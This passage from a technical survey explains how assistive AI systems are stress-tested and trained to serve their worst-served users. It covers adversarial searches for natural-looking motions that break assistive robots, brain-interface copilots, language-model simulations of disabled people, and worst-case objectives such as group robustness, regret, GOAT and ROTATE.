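where R is the robot's score, D measures how far her movements differ from those of the original simulated person, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. If λ is zero, she does whatever harms the score most. If it is very large, she moves like the original person and the robot does well. The values in between produce the most interesting cases, in which she moves almost normally and the robot still fails.

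A second program, called a discriminator, estimates D by learning to tell the new person's movements from 40 recordings of the original person, totaling ten minutes. At the same time, the new person learns to make its movements harder to tell apart from the recordings. The researchers repeated this for 54 values of λ, choosing more values where a small change in λ made the movements suddenly look more natural.

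Each result then becomes a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows naturalness, which is the share of movements that the discriminator accepts as the original person's. The vertical axis shows the damage to the robot's score, from 0 to 1. A line through the outermost points shows the worst damage the search found at each level of naturalness, and the area under that line measures how fragile the robot is. For example, if a robot failed completely at every level of naturalness up to 0.6 and worked perfectly above that, the area would be 0.6.

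The search found many failures with the ordinary robot at naturalness levels between 0.4 and 0.8. The researchers then compared this robot with three others that had trained differently.

| Training | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with one simulated person | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| With three simulated people | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| With itches anywhere on both arms, inferring the kind of person from recent movements (PALM) | 0.668 | 0.95 |
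| Ordinary, then continued with failures from the search | 0.473 | 1.0 |

Success rates don't show the most important difference between the robots, which is how easily they break. Even among robots with perfect success, some were much more fragile than others. Practising with three people made the robot somewhat harder to break, but it then failed about one attempt in six, a common trade-off in robust training. He et al. write that the existing robust methods improved on ordinary training, but their own figures show that PALM had a larger area than ordinary training, which makes it slightly worse on this measure.

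In the best robot's continued training, 15 per cent of the practice was with people who had caused failures. Its area fell by a quarter, and its success rate did not drop. The comparison favours this robot because it had practised with people found by the same kind of search that later scored it. There were also still many failures left to find.

The researchers checked the search with eight novices in virtual reality and do not report that any of them was disabled. The novices watched three successful sessions and then made similar movements in their own ways, which probably kept them close to what the robot expected. The search had found equally natural movements that did more damage. One of the researchers then tried to make the robots fail and found one of the two easier to break, because just extending an arm could send it into an unstable spin. That robot had the larger area, which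 is encouraging but is only one comparison.

For disabled people, the main difficulty is what counts as "natural". The discriminator learned this from a simulated person, so it might give a low naturalness score to someone whose arm moves in spasms, and a developer might then dismiss a failure with her as far-fetched. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only as good as the simulated people behind it. They add that many tasks have a standard way of doing them, such as dressing, where the person begins by extending an arm. But some people need help with dressing because they can't extend an arm.

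The discriminator also has no memory, so it judges each moment separately. It could miss what is unusual about a series of movements, such as those of an arm that gradually tires. Fifteen other people checked the naturalness scores, but they too compared still images.

### A copilot for a paralysed man

In at least one study, an assistant trained in simulation helped a disabled person more than it helped the healthy participants. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes tests with three healthy people and a man with a spinal cord injury who could not move his legs. Each wore a cap that records electrical activity from the scalp. The man tried to move his left leg, right leg or both legs, or kept still, and a program called a decoder turned these four signals into cursor movements left, right, up or down.

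Signals from the scalp are noisy, so the cursor tends to wander. The researchers added an AI copilot that tracks the cursor's path, estimates which of nine possible targets the person wants, and pulls the cursor towards the most likely one. They trained it by reinforcement learning with artificial decoder signals, rewarding it for moving the cursor towards the right target. The training ran for 1.2 million steps, according to the supplement to the study's published version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025).

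The targets were 2.3 centimetres wide, and a participant had to hold the cursor on one for half a second. With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 4.33 times as many targets per minute as without it, and the healthy participants hit 2.26 times as many. The abstract of the published version, which Special Education Today quotes, gives the man's improvement as 3.9 times. Most of the benefit came from settling on a target, which took a median of 4.74 seconds without the copilot and 0.05 seconds with it. Reaching a target did not become significantly faster.

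The design probably explains much of this success. The decoder had already learned from about 20 minutes of each person's own recordings, so the copilot only had to cope with an unsteady cursor, which is much easier to simulate than a person. The list of targets was also fixed in advance. A copilot like this could get in the way of someone who wanted to do something not on the list.

But the researchers could test the copilot only with people whose signals the decoder could read, so the improvement of 4.33 times comes from one man. They tried two other people with paraplegia for one day each but stopped because the decoder could not reliably read their attempted leg movements. Lee and colleagues stress that these two might have managed with other actions, such as imagining a different movement, but the researchers did not look for any. Even the man who took part had one day of strong phantom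 pain on which they could not train a good decoder, so the figure leaves out that day. They also had to retrain his decoder twice during the study, which none of the healthy participants needed.

An experiment with a robot arm shows why a large improvement can still leave someone badly served. Participants had to pick up a particular block and put it on a particular cross. The arm's copilot followed hand-written rules and was not trained in simulation. It found the objects with a camera and grasped or released a block whenever the arm came close enough.

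| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The man could now do something that had been impossible for him, but he still failed in more than two thirds of the trials. He did much better on a longer task with four blocks, in which participants could correct their mistakes. He placed 93 per cent of the blocks correctly, compared with 100 per cent for the others, but he took a median of 392 seconds, while they took 136.

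A few laboratory sessions also reveal little about how an assistant would handle someone's pain, fatigue and changing habits. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, who used a brain implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He used it without researchers present and kept a full-time job. His system decodes attempted speech and cursor movements, so the study did not test a copilot. But a copilot would need use on that scale before anyone could judge how it handled days when he was tired or in pain.

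### Disabled characters written by language models

A developer who wants to train a chatbot for disabled users might ask a language model to simulate those users. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) tested how realistic such simulations are. They asked three models to imagine being a person with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or simply "a disability" and to write a social media post. They then compared the results with about 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people.

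Depending on the model, 96 to nearly 100 per cent of the generated posts were positive in tone, while 53 per cent of the real posts were negative. A program that looks for signs of depression found moderate or severe signs in 47 per cent of the real posts but in none of GPT-4o-mini's, even when that model was writing as someone with depression. Words such as "journey", "grateful" and "community" were more common in the models' posts, while "job", "pain" and "doctor" were more common in the real ones.

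The contrast is probably exaggerated. People often go to forums when something is wrong, and one of the six forums was about depression. The models were also told to introduce themselves, which encourages a cheerful tone, and all three date from 2024 or earlier. But the difference is still large, and it resembles the excessive politeness of simulated customers. A chatbot trained with these characters would encounter many users who were proud of their journey but few who were angry about losing a job.

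Language models do not always portray disabled people so positively. Bombieri and colleagues cite another study in which models, including Gemini 2.5, filled in questionnaires as though they were disabled people. The models gave these personas less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. The stereotype apparently depends on the kind of writing, so a developer who corrected the excessive cheerfulness might end up with a gloomy stereotype instead.

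A character can also match a person's life but not how she communicates. The caregivers and professionals whom Wu and colleagues interviewed thought the simulated people with Down syndrome often had plausible interests and needed the right kinds of support. But the characters gave long, polished answers that followed the same pattern each time, and they were always pleasant. One participant recognised her stepbrother in a character who liked to help with cooking. She explained that her stepbrother would never say so, but he would jump up and do it if someone asked for help in the kitchen.

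That difference would matter in training because an assistant could learn from the talkative character to wait until the user says what he wants. With the stepbrother, who needed an invitation, it would wait for a request that never came.

The interviews also have a weakness, since none of the participants had Down syndrome. One thought only "very high functioning" people could work as waiters or in customer service. She may be right about the people she knows, but a designer who relied on her judgement might build her assumptions into the characters.

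### Why simulation does not replace participation

Critics of simulated disability raise concerns that better models would not resolve. *NeuroDivSim* (Beckefeld and Detjen, 2026) reviews research on exercises in which designers briefly imitate an impairment, for example by wearing a blindfold. Designers may mistake the exercise for the experience of living with a disability, and some come away with a lower opinion of what disabled people can do. A newly blindfolded designer is frightened and clumsy, and does not know the methods that someone who has been blind for years uses. The simulators that add weakness or a tremor to a standard body leave out similar methods.

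This is HCD summarises Treviranus's position as "full participation, not personas". In her view, disabled people should help define the problem, not just comment on a finished design. A simulated partner can show whether an assistant completes a task, but not whether it was the right task. Erickson and colleagues chose tasks that adults who need physical help commonly request, which they could do only because someone had asked those adults.

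Beckefeld and Detjen propose a more limited use of simulation. In their tool, a language model describes a task, such as booking a hotel, and the designer corrects the description. A program with fixed rules then works through the steps with settings for attention, memory and reading difficulty. In their example, the simulated booking takes 373 seconds with general settings, 389 with settings based on research about dyslexia, and 399 with settings based on research about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The researchers chose the exact settings by judgement and say that the times do not predict what real people would do. The tool is meant to help designers find steps that may cause trouble, so that they know what to ask about. This avoids speaking for disabled people, although a hurried designer could still mistake the simulated times for measurements.

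Participation has limits too. A handful of people cannot represent everyone with the same diagnosis, and a study can lose the people its system serves worst, as when the decoder could not read two volunteers' signals. People also should not have to be hit by a robot so that it can learn, a point He and colleagues make about methods in which a robot fails with a real person, who then has to correct it.

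Their search suggests one way to combine the two. It learned what counts as natural movement from only ten minutes of recordings, which they note could come from real people. If a woman with spasms in her arm recorded those ten minutes, the search could use her movements as the norm and look for failures close to them in a simulator, where the robot could not hurt her. She could then watch the failures and tell the developers which ones would matter to her.

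## Training objectives that protect the worst-served users

A developer who knows how an assistant fails, and with whom, still has to decide how much each failure should count in training. If the objective is average performance, that depends on how often the assistant encounters the partners it fails. Other objectives give more weight to the people it serves worst, so a different assistant can score best.

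### Five objectives and three policies

The fixed, cautious and asking policies show how the objectives differ. The fixed policy scores 10 with common users and 0 with rare ones, the cautious policy scores 6 and 8, and the policy that asks first scores 9 and 7. Rare users make up 5 per cent of the population. As before, V(a, h) is assistant a's mean score with partner h, and p(h) is the probability of drawing h.

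The average objective, Σ p(h) × V(a, h), weights each partner by its share of the population. The fixed policy again ranks first, with a score of 9.5.

The worst-group objective sorts partners into groups and selects the assistant with the highest value of

min over g of V(a, g),

where V(a, g) is the mean score with group g. This rates an assistant by its result with the group it serves worst. The worst results are 0 for the fixed policy, 6 for the cautious one and 7 for asking, so asking comes first. Asking also averages at least 7 whatever the real share of rare users turns out to be, whereas the fixed policy's average could fall to 0.

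Someone has to define the groups for that objective. Conditional value at risk, a measure that is common in finance, needs only a score for each user. It is

(1/α) × ∫₀^α Q(u) du,

where α is a fraction that the developer chooses, and Q(u) is the score of the user a fraction u of the way up a list that starts with the worst-served. In other words, it is the mean score among the worst-served fraction α of users. Take α as 10 per cent. Under the fixed policy, the worst-served tenth consists of all the rare users, who get 0, and an equal number of common users, who get 10, so the mean is 5. The cautious policy gets 6, because common users do worst under it and fill the whole tenth. Asking gets 8.

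Which policy ranks first depends on the fraction α. For any α of at least 5 per cent, the fixed policy's mean is 10 − 0.5/α and the asking policy's is 9 − 0.1/α, so the fixed policy ranks first again once α exceeds 40 per cent. Luck can also distort the measure if the developer applies it to single conversations. The worst tenth will then include common users whose conversations happened to go badly, and giving them extra weight does not help rare users.

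Distributionally robust optimisation deals with uncertainty about the mix of users. The developer starts from a reference mix p, such as the proportions in last year's records, and selects the assistant with the highest value of

min over q in B of Σ q(h) × V(a, h),

where B contains every mix q within a chosen distance of p. This rates an assistant by its average under the least favourable of those mixes. If the share of rare users can move up or down by 5 percentage points, the fixed policy's least favourable mix has 10 per cent rare users. It still averages 9.0 there, ahead of 8.8 for asking. If the share can rise to 15 per cent, the averages are 8.5 and 8.7, and asking comes first.

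Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that a broad set of mixes can make a model too pessimistic, because the set includes mixes that will never occur. They define groups in advance and allow any mix of them. This is equivalent to the worst-group objective, because the least favourable mix consists entirely of the worst-served group. Conditional value at risk is also a special case, in which each user's weight can rise by at most a factor of 1/α. With α at 10 per cent, the rare users' share can rise tenfold to 50 per cent, and the fixed policy then averages 5, as before.

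The last objective, minimax regret, selects the assistant with the lowest value of

max over h of [V*(h) − V(a, h)],

where V*(h) is the best score that any assistant could get with partner h. It compares each user's result with the best she could have had and rates the assistant by the largest shortfall. The best available scores are 10 with common users and 8 with rare ones, so the largest regrets are 8 for the fixed policy, 4 for the cautious one and 1 for asking. The regret of 1 is the cost of the question, which an assistant that knew everyone's type in advance would not need to ask.

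| Measure | Fixed | Cautious | Ask first | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.5 | 6.1 | 8.9 | Fixed |
| Worst group | 0 | 6 | 7 | Ask first |
| Mean over the worst-served 10% | 5 | 6 | 8 | Ask first |
| Least favourable mix, 0–10% rare users | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.8 | Fixed |
| Least favourable mix, 0–15% rare users | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.7 | Ask first |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 8 | 4 | 1 | Ask first |

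The table leaves out policies that choose at random. An assistant that tossed a coin for each user to decide whether to ask first or work cautiously would average 7.5 with each type of user, which is better than the worst result from always asking first, 7.

### Shifting weight towards badly served groups

A developer cannot list every policy that a neural network might follow and compare them in a table. Training has to improve the assistant gradually while keeping track of which group is doing worst. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the rough idea as finding the group with the highest loss, training only on that group, and repeating. (A loss is a score where lower is better.) The full algorithm changes its focus more smoothly by giving each group a weight and alternating between two updates:

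1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, then divide all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.
2. Adjust the assistant to reduce the weighted loss, so that groups with larger weights have more influence.

Suppose the assistant follows the fixed policy and its loss is 10 minus its score, which gives a loss of 0 for common users and 10 for rare ones. The weights start at 0.95 for common users and 0.05 for rare ones, and the step size is 0.5. Before rescaling, the common group's weight stays at 0.95 because exp(0) is 1, and the rare group's becomes 0.05 × exp(5), or about 7.42. Dividing by the total of 8.37 gives the rare group a weight of about 0.89.

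With that weight, the fixed policy's average is only 1.1, while the cautious policy averages 7.8 and asking 7.2. If the assistant could switch at once to whichever policy was best, training would continue like this:

| Round | Policy | Loss with common users | Loss with rare users | Rare group's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 0 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Cautious | 4 | 2 | 0.74 |
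| 3 | Ask first | 1 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 4 | Cautious | 4 | 2 | 0.74 |

From the second round on, the assistant alternates between caution and asking. Its average over those rounds is 7.5 with each type of user, the same as with the coin toss. This is one reason proofs about such algorithms often concern an average over many rounds rather than the final version. Real training moves in smaller steps. With a step size of 0.05, the rare group's weight would rise to only 8 per cent in the first round. In the second, it would rise to just over 12.5 per cent, the point at which asking overtakes the fixed policy.

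The algorithm requires a group label for each person during training. These labels are hard to get for records of real people but easy to get for simulated partners, because the program selects each partner itself. Sagawa and colleagues assume that the model will not have these labels once it is in use.

A group can also dominate the weights because it has more users. If 95 common users each have a loss of 1 and five rare users each have a loss of 10, the common group's total loss is 95 and the rare group's is 50, although the rare users are far worse served. The algorithm in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* avoids this by sampling every group equally often. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses each group's mean loss instead of its total. Its groups are sets of maths problems, sorted by how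 often a language model solves them, so the same method can keep training from neglecting hard problems as well as badly served users.

If a group's weight falls too low, the assistant may stop training with that group, and the program stops measuring how well the assistant serves it. Villin and colleagues prevent this in their version for teamwork by drawing a partner at random, regardless of the weights, 5 per cent of the time.

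A small group may also do worse in real use than in training, because a few examples represent it poorly. Sagawa and colleagues allow for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples from the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. A group with 25 examples gets an extra C/5, while one with 2,500 gets C/50. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) addresses the same problem by altering the examples. Before each update, its algorithm searches for a variation on each example that raises the loss, with a penalty for large changes. A developer with recordings of only three people who use head switches could in principle use such a method to prepare an assistant for others who use them slightly differently. But neither method helps if a new user works in an entirely different way.

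### Preference training for several groups

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. Someone reads two replies to the same message and chooses one, and training then makes the model more likely to write the chosen reply and less likely to write the other. In a common method called direct preference optimisation, the loss for each comparison is

−log σ(β × h),

where h measures how far training has shifted the model's probabilities towards the chosen reply and away from the rejected one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. The loss is 0.69 before training and falls towards zero as the model comes to favour the chosen reply.

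Ordinary training averages this loss over all the comparisons, so the group that supplies most of them has the most influence. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, calculate the mean loss for each group and minimise the highest one, using the alternating algorithm. They draw comparisons in proportion to group size but divide each loss by the group's share of the data. A group with 5 per cent of the data therefore comes up one time in twenty, with its loss multiplied by twenty. (The researchers shorten the method's name to GRPO, which more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, the unrelated algorithm that Panaganti and colleagues build on.)

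Group Robust Preference Optimization adds the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model has this information when it answers. The method helps when the model has learned less about the user's group, either because there is little data or because the group's preferences are harder to learn. It does not solve the problem of a rare user whom the assistant fails to recognise, as in the three-policy example, where average training already serves rare users well once the assistant has each user's type.

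Ramesh and colleagues first tested the new method on artificial data with two groups and 300 comparisons. The groups differed in size, in the replies they were comparing, or in both. In all three cases, it gave the worse-off group a lower loss than ordinary training did. It also did better than weighting each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size. That weighting has no effect when the groups are the same size, even if one is much harder to learn.

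They then used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to train Gemma-2B, a small language model from 2024. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred reply and a random alternative as the rejected one. Over five training runs, the robust method achieved lower loss than ordinary training for the worst-served country and ranked the two answers correctly more often. It also narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries.

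The algorithm gave extra weight to two countries where the model had been weakest before this stage of training. If the researchers number the countries in the order they list them, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data of the five. So the worst-served group was not necessarily the rarest, and an objective that only boosted small groups could have taken weight away from a country where the model performed poorly.

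The experiment also shows that the choice of groups matters. Because the researchers used only the most popular answer from each country, training treated every Nigerian as though they agreed with the most popular Nigerian answer. Results for the worst-served country can therefore improve without improving for the worst-served people in it. Matching survey answers is also much simpler than helping someone over a long conversation.

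Ramesh and colleagues say that their method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. They acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group may lower average performance too much. They propose a setting that balances the two aims but leave open how to choose its value.

### Partners nobody can help

A partner's own behaviour can limit what any assistant achieves with it. Suppose a designer adds a simulated cook who throws away every soup, so that all three policies score 0 with it. Each policy's worst-group score is then 0, so the worst-group objective ranks them equally. Their largest regrets are still 8, 4 and 1, because no assistant could have done better with this cook, so each policy's regret with it is 0.

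If an algorithm gives more weight to partners with low scores, it may keep drawing hopeless ones, from whom the assistant learns nothing. Villin and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer regret as the training objective. The danger is greater when a program generates new partners by searching for low scores, because the easiest way for a partner to lower the team's score in a cooperative game is sabotage. In chess, by contrast, an opponent that learns to lower a player's score is good practice.

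Regret can also make the reweighting steadier. If the program updates the weights with regrets of 0 and 8 instead of losses of 0 and 10, the rare group's weight rises to about 0.74, which makes asking the best policy by a narrow margin. Asking has a regret of 1 with both groups, so the weights stop changing and the assistant keeps asking.

The drawback is that the designer has to find the best score available with each partner, usually by training a separate agent for that partner. Villin and colleagues used 10 million steps of play for each estimate, compared with at most 40 million for the policy they were evaluating. They suggest that raw scores are good enough if the designer removes partners with whom the assistant can't affect the score. They also recommend raw scores where a result below some level is unacceptable, as in surgery.

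Regret may undervalue users who can achieve little even with good help. If one user scores 1 out of a possible 2 and a more common user scores 9 out of a possible 10, both have a regret of 1. Minimax regret treats these shortfalls as equally serious, although the first user has lost half of what she could have had and is much worse off. Whether that is right is an ethical question, and the answer may differ between a cooking game and help with eating.

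### GOAT: searching for partners the assistant handles badly

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes GOAT, a method that searches for partners with high regret while trying to exclude saboteurs. Its tests in the cooking game included human partners.

The researchers record 100,000 games between a varied population of agents that have already learned to play. They then train a generative model to summarise a player's behaviour in 16 numbers and to reproduce that behaviour from the numbers. Changing the numbers produces a different partner, which may combine the habits of several of the original agents. The researchers then freeze the model so that it stops learning.

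A second program, the adversary, chooses the 16 numbers. In each round, the resulting partner plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the assistant. The regret is

score(partner, copy of partner) − score(partner, assistant).

The adversary learns to choose numbers that raise the regret, while the assistant learns to lower it. The generative model is frozen, so the adversary can choose only partners that resemble the recorded agents, none of which had learned to sabotage a game.

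Freezing the model was not enough. When the researchers had the adversary minimise the raw score instead of maximising regret, it kept returning to partners that did very little, including one that stood still in a corner. Two copies of that partner would also score about zero, so there is no regret, and an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing it. When the adversary maximised regret, it moved from one kind of partner to another during training, presumably because the assistant learned to work with each.

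Chaudhary and colleagues then recruited 40 people online. Each played six rounds, with GOAT's assistant and five others in random order. In a kitchen where players could make either onion or tomato soup, teams with GOAT's assistant scored 38 per cent more than teams with the assistant from GAMMA, the previous best method. In a simpler kitchen, the two teams' scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the highest possible score. GAMMA also uses a generative model of partners but draws them at random, so the comparison suggests that choosing partners by regret can help with people as well as in simulation.

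The statistical tests probably overstate how certain the result is. One reported p-value is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which a comparison of 40 people could hardly produce, so the tests may have treated repeated measurements of the same person as independent. The researchers also report average scores but not how the worst-served players did, so a training method that targets the largest regret may have raised the average without helping them.

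GOAT also cannot find a kind of partner that its generative model cannot produce. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends heavily on having enough data to train that model.

### ROTATE: difficult but competent partners

In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) train each new partner from scratch instead of choosing one from a frozen model. This allows a wider search but brings back the risk of sabotage, and they show that training partners to maximise regret does not remove it. In one example, a partner chooses between an option that earns the team 5 points whatever the assistant does and one that earns 1 point or 0, depending on what the assistant does. Regret is possible only with the second option, so a partner that maximises regret chooses it, even though the team always scores lower.

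The researchers therefore also reward the partner for being someone with whom a good assistant could succeed. In the simpler of their two objectives, the partner learns to maximise

regret + λ × V*(h),

where V*(h) is its score with its best response, a separate agent that learns to work with it as well as possible. A larger λ puts more emphasis on competence. If possible scores run from 0 to 10, the researchers' theorem guarantees that a partner that maximises this objective with λ at 1 can reach at least 5 with its best response. With λ at 4, it can reach at least 8.

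A partner can still pass this test and behave badly in situations that arise only with the assistant. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. The robot looks competent with its best response, which keeps its distance, but an assistant that comes too close once cannot restart it. ROTATE's full objective therefore also measures competence from situations that the partner reaches while playing with the assistant. This discourages sabotage, but it could also exclude behaviour that some people cannot help. For example, the objective might not distinguish the robot from a person who has to rest for several minutes after someone bumps into her.

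In a short game with an option to sabotage, partners that maximised only regret chose sabotage almost every time in more than a third of the possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it. ROTATE adds each new partner to a growing collection, and the assistant's practice partners are drawn from it with equal probability. The researchers avoided concentrating on the worst partner because some regret is unavoidable. If one partner always takes the left of two objects and another always takes the right, an assistant that has to choose at the same moment, without knowing which partner it has, cannot suit both.

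The researchers tested ROTATE in five kitchens and in a game where two players collect apples, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar simulated partners in each setting. In five of the six settings, ROTATE had both the highest average score of the seven methods and the highest score with its worst partner. In the kitchens, its score with the worst partner was still only 34 to 56 per cent of the best score available with that partner.

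The tests also included a method that trains assistants with partners that minimise the raw score. Its assistants collected 19 per cent of the apples, while ROTATE's collected 89.5 per cent. But this method came first in a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone, so preparing for an unhelpful partner does little harm there. ROTATE's advantage is therefore greatest where the players need each other.

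ROTATE was not tested with people. The closest substitute was a set of simulated players cloned from Carroll and colleagues' recordings of human play, and with these partners ROTATE matched or exceeded the strongest alternative in all five kitchens. Every other test partner had to be competent, so the results provide little evidence about users who would struggle even with excellent help.

### Users who could not manage with a copy of themselves

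GOAT's measure of regret can miss a user whom the assistant serves badly. This conclusion comes from analyzing the formula, not from an experiment. GOAT compares the assistant's score with the score the partner gets when paired with a copy of itself, which is a fair standard only if two such people could manage the task together. Suppose two copies of the rare user would score 0. The fixed policy also scores 0 with her, so her measured regret is 0 − 0 = 0. Her true regret is 8, because the cautious policy would score 8 with her.

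The adversary would then choose any partner with a measured regret of even 0.1 over her. If the assistant somehow learned to score 7 with her, her measured regret would fall to −7, making the adversary even less likely to choose her again.

Many people who rely on help could be in this position. Two people who each need a robot to feed them could not feed each other, although both might eat well with a good robot. Similarly, in the cooking game, two copies of the onion-passing program from Biswas and colleagues' experiment would fill the counters and never make soup. The HSP agent also scored 0 with this program, so its measured regret is 0. But the MEP agent scored 43 with it, so the HSP agent's true regret was at least 43.

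GOAT's measure can miss a failure, but apart from chance it never overstates regret, because it uses a copy of the partner as the benchmark and the best possible partner would do at least as well as the copy. However, using a copy also excludes the partner standing in the corner. A score of 0 with a copy does not show whether a different kind of partner could help.

The blind spot may have made little difference in GOAT's experiments, because the recorded agents had learned to cook together and few would have failed when paired with copies of themselves. It would matter more if a developer trained the generative model on recordings of people who depend on help.

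ROTATE avoids this problem in principle because it trains a separate best response for each partner. If that training succeeded with the rare user, it would find the score of 8 and measure her regret correctly. But the training may not find the best response. When Wang and colleagues trained new best responses for five partners in one kitchen, with twice as much practice, the average score hardly changed. But one partner's score rose from 113 to 137, so ROTATE had underestimated that partner's regret by at least 23 points. In another kitchen, the measured regret stayed below zero after the eighth round, which is impossible for true regret. The best response may be especially hard to find for a rare user who needs an unusual kind of help.

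The emphasis on competence can also exclude her. If the designer requires partners to be capable of scoring 9, she does not qualify, because the best anyone can do with her is 8. Giving competence extra weight, without requiring it, can have the same effect. Under the fixed policy, ROTATE's simpler objective gives her a value of 8 + 8λ, while a common user, with no regret and a best score of 10, gets 10λ. Once λ exceeds 4, the search would favour the common user, even though the assistant already serves that user perfectly and fails her completely.

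## What worst-case training gains, what it costs and whom it misses

Training an AI to protect the users it serves worst may make it serve everyone else less well. Villin and colleagues measured both effects in two games. In each game, they trained one policy to maximize the average score, one to maximize the worst score and one to minimize the largest regret. Training to maximize the worst score lowered the average in the first game and raised it in the second.

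### A cost in the prisoner's dilemma

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, which the agent plays for three rounds with the same partner. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0.

The researchers wrote nine partners by hand. One always cooperates, one always defects, one acts at random, and the others react to the agent, for example by copying its last move. The agent also plays with a copy of itself. For the test, the researchers generated 512 new partners by adding randomness to the original nine.

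| Policy trained for | Average | Worst score | Largest regret | Average, new partners | Worst score, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 |
| Worst score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 |
| Largest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 |

The payoffs explain most of this. The policy trained for the average roughly follows the rule of cooperating until the partner defects. Against a partner that always defects, that rule earns nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other two, for a total of 2. Defecting in every round earns 3, the most possible with this partner.

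But defecting first loses points with a partner that cooperates until someone defects. The agent earns 5 points, then 1 and 1, for a total of 7, when it could have earned 13 by cooperating twice and defecting at the end. The agent has to make its first move before it knows anything about its partner, so no policy can earn 3 from the other partner and 13 from this one.

Some of the lost points were probably avoidable. Training to raise the worst score concentrated on the partner that always defects, so the policy got no practice with cooperative ones. The researchers found that it had not learned how to respond when its partner cooperated, and they suggest that another policy could have had the same worst score and better results elsewhere. Paired with a copy of itself, the policy earned 3 points where two cooperators would have earned 12, and this gap of 9 was its largest regret.

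This policy had the higher average with the new partners. The added randomness may have made cooperative partners less reliable and defectors occasionally generous, and both changes favour defection. The game is also a poor model of assistance, because one player can gain at the other's expense.

### Gains on both measures in a kitchen

The second game is a version of the cooking game with tomato soup, in which each player sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. The agents had memory and trained with ten simulated partners that differed in how much they cared about the other player's reward and how strongly they avoided losses. The researchers made a second set of partners the same way from different random numbers, and also used partners from Melting Pot, a standard set of tests for agents in groups. The scores combine results from two kitchens and three training runs.

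| Policy trained for | Training partners: average | Worst | New partners: average | Worst | Melting Pot partners: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
| Worst score | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
| Largest regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |

Here the policy trained to maximize its worst score also had the best average, even with the training partners. Average training therefore didn't find the policy with the highest possible average, which must be at least 266.9 because the worst-case policy reached that score.

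Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing weights worked like a curriculum, making the agent explore more and learn faster. With equal weights, the agent never learned to work with at least one partner in one of the kitchens. Average training might catch up if it ran longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers could calculate every score and training update exactly, so average training had no such difficulty, and protecting the worst score had to lower the average.

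The games also differ in how early the agent must commit. The first move in the dilemma is a third of the game. In the cooking game, an agent with memory can watch its partner for a while and lose little, so serving one partner well conflicts less with serving another.

The protection carried over only partly to new partners. With the training partners, the worst score was 128.5 points higher than under average training, but with the new ones only 32.4 points higher. The policy trained for the worst score also fell 266 points short of the best available score with one new partner. It did much better with the Melting Pot partners, so the benefit depends heavily on the partner. Every partner in these experiments was simulated, and most of the new ones were generated the same way as the training partners. A real beginner or disabled cook could differ from the training partners far more than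 these did.

Some research on language models also finds little or no loss in average performance from worst-case training. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, trained models by comparing their replies with other replies to the same prompt. The ordinary method maximises the average chance of winning a comparison, while theirs gives more weight to the comparisons that go badly. Their models won about as often as ordinary ones on general preference, and 1 to 3 percentage points more often on safety. But these results concern difficult prompts and don't show whether some people are badly served. A model could do well on every prompt for most of the people who send it and still fail the same small group each time.

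### How far the guarantee reaches

Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for partners the agent has never met. It builds on their limit on how much an agent's score can differ between two similar partners. If every new partner is within distance ε of some training partner, the worst score with new partners is higher than

W − ε × T² × r / 2,

where W is the best worst score that any policy can achieve with the training partners, T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward in one step.

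The number of steps, T, is squared because a small difference in behaviour changes both the reward at that step and the situation for the rest of the game. A difference at the first step can affect all the later steps, a difference at the second can affect one fewer, and so on, which adds up to about T²/2.

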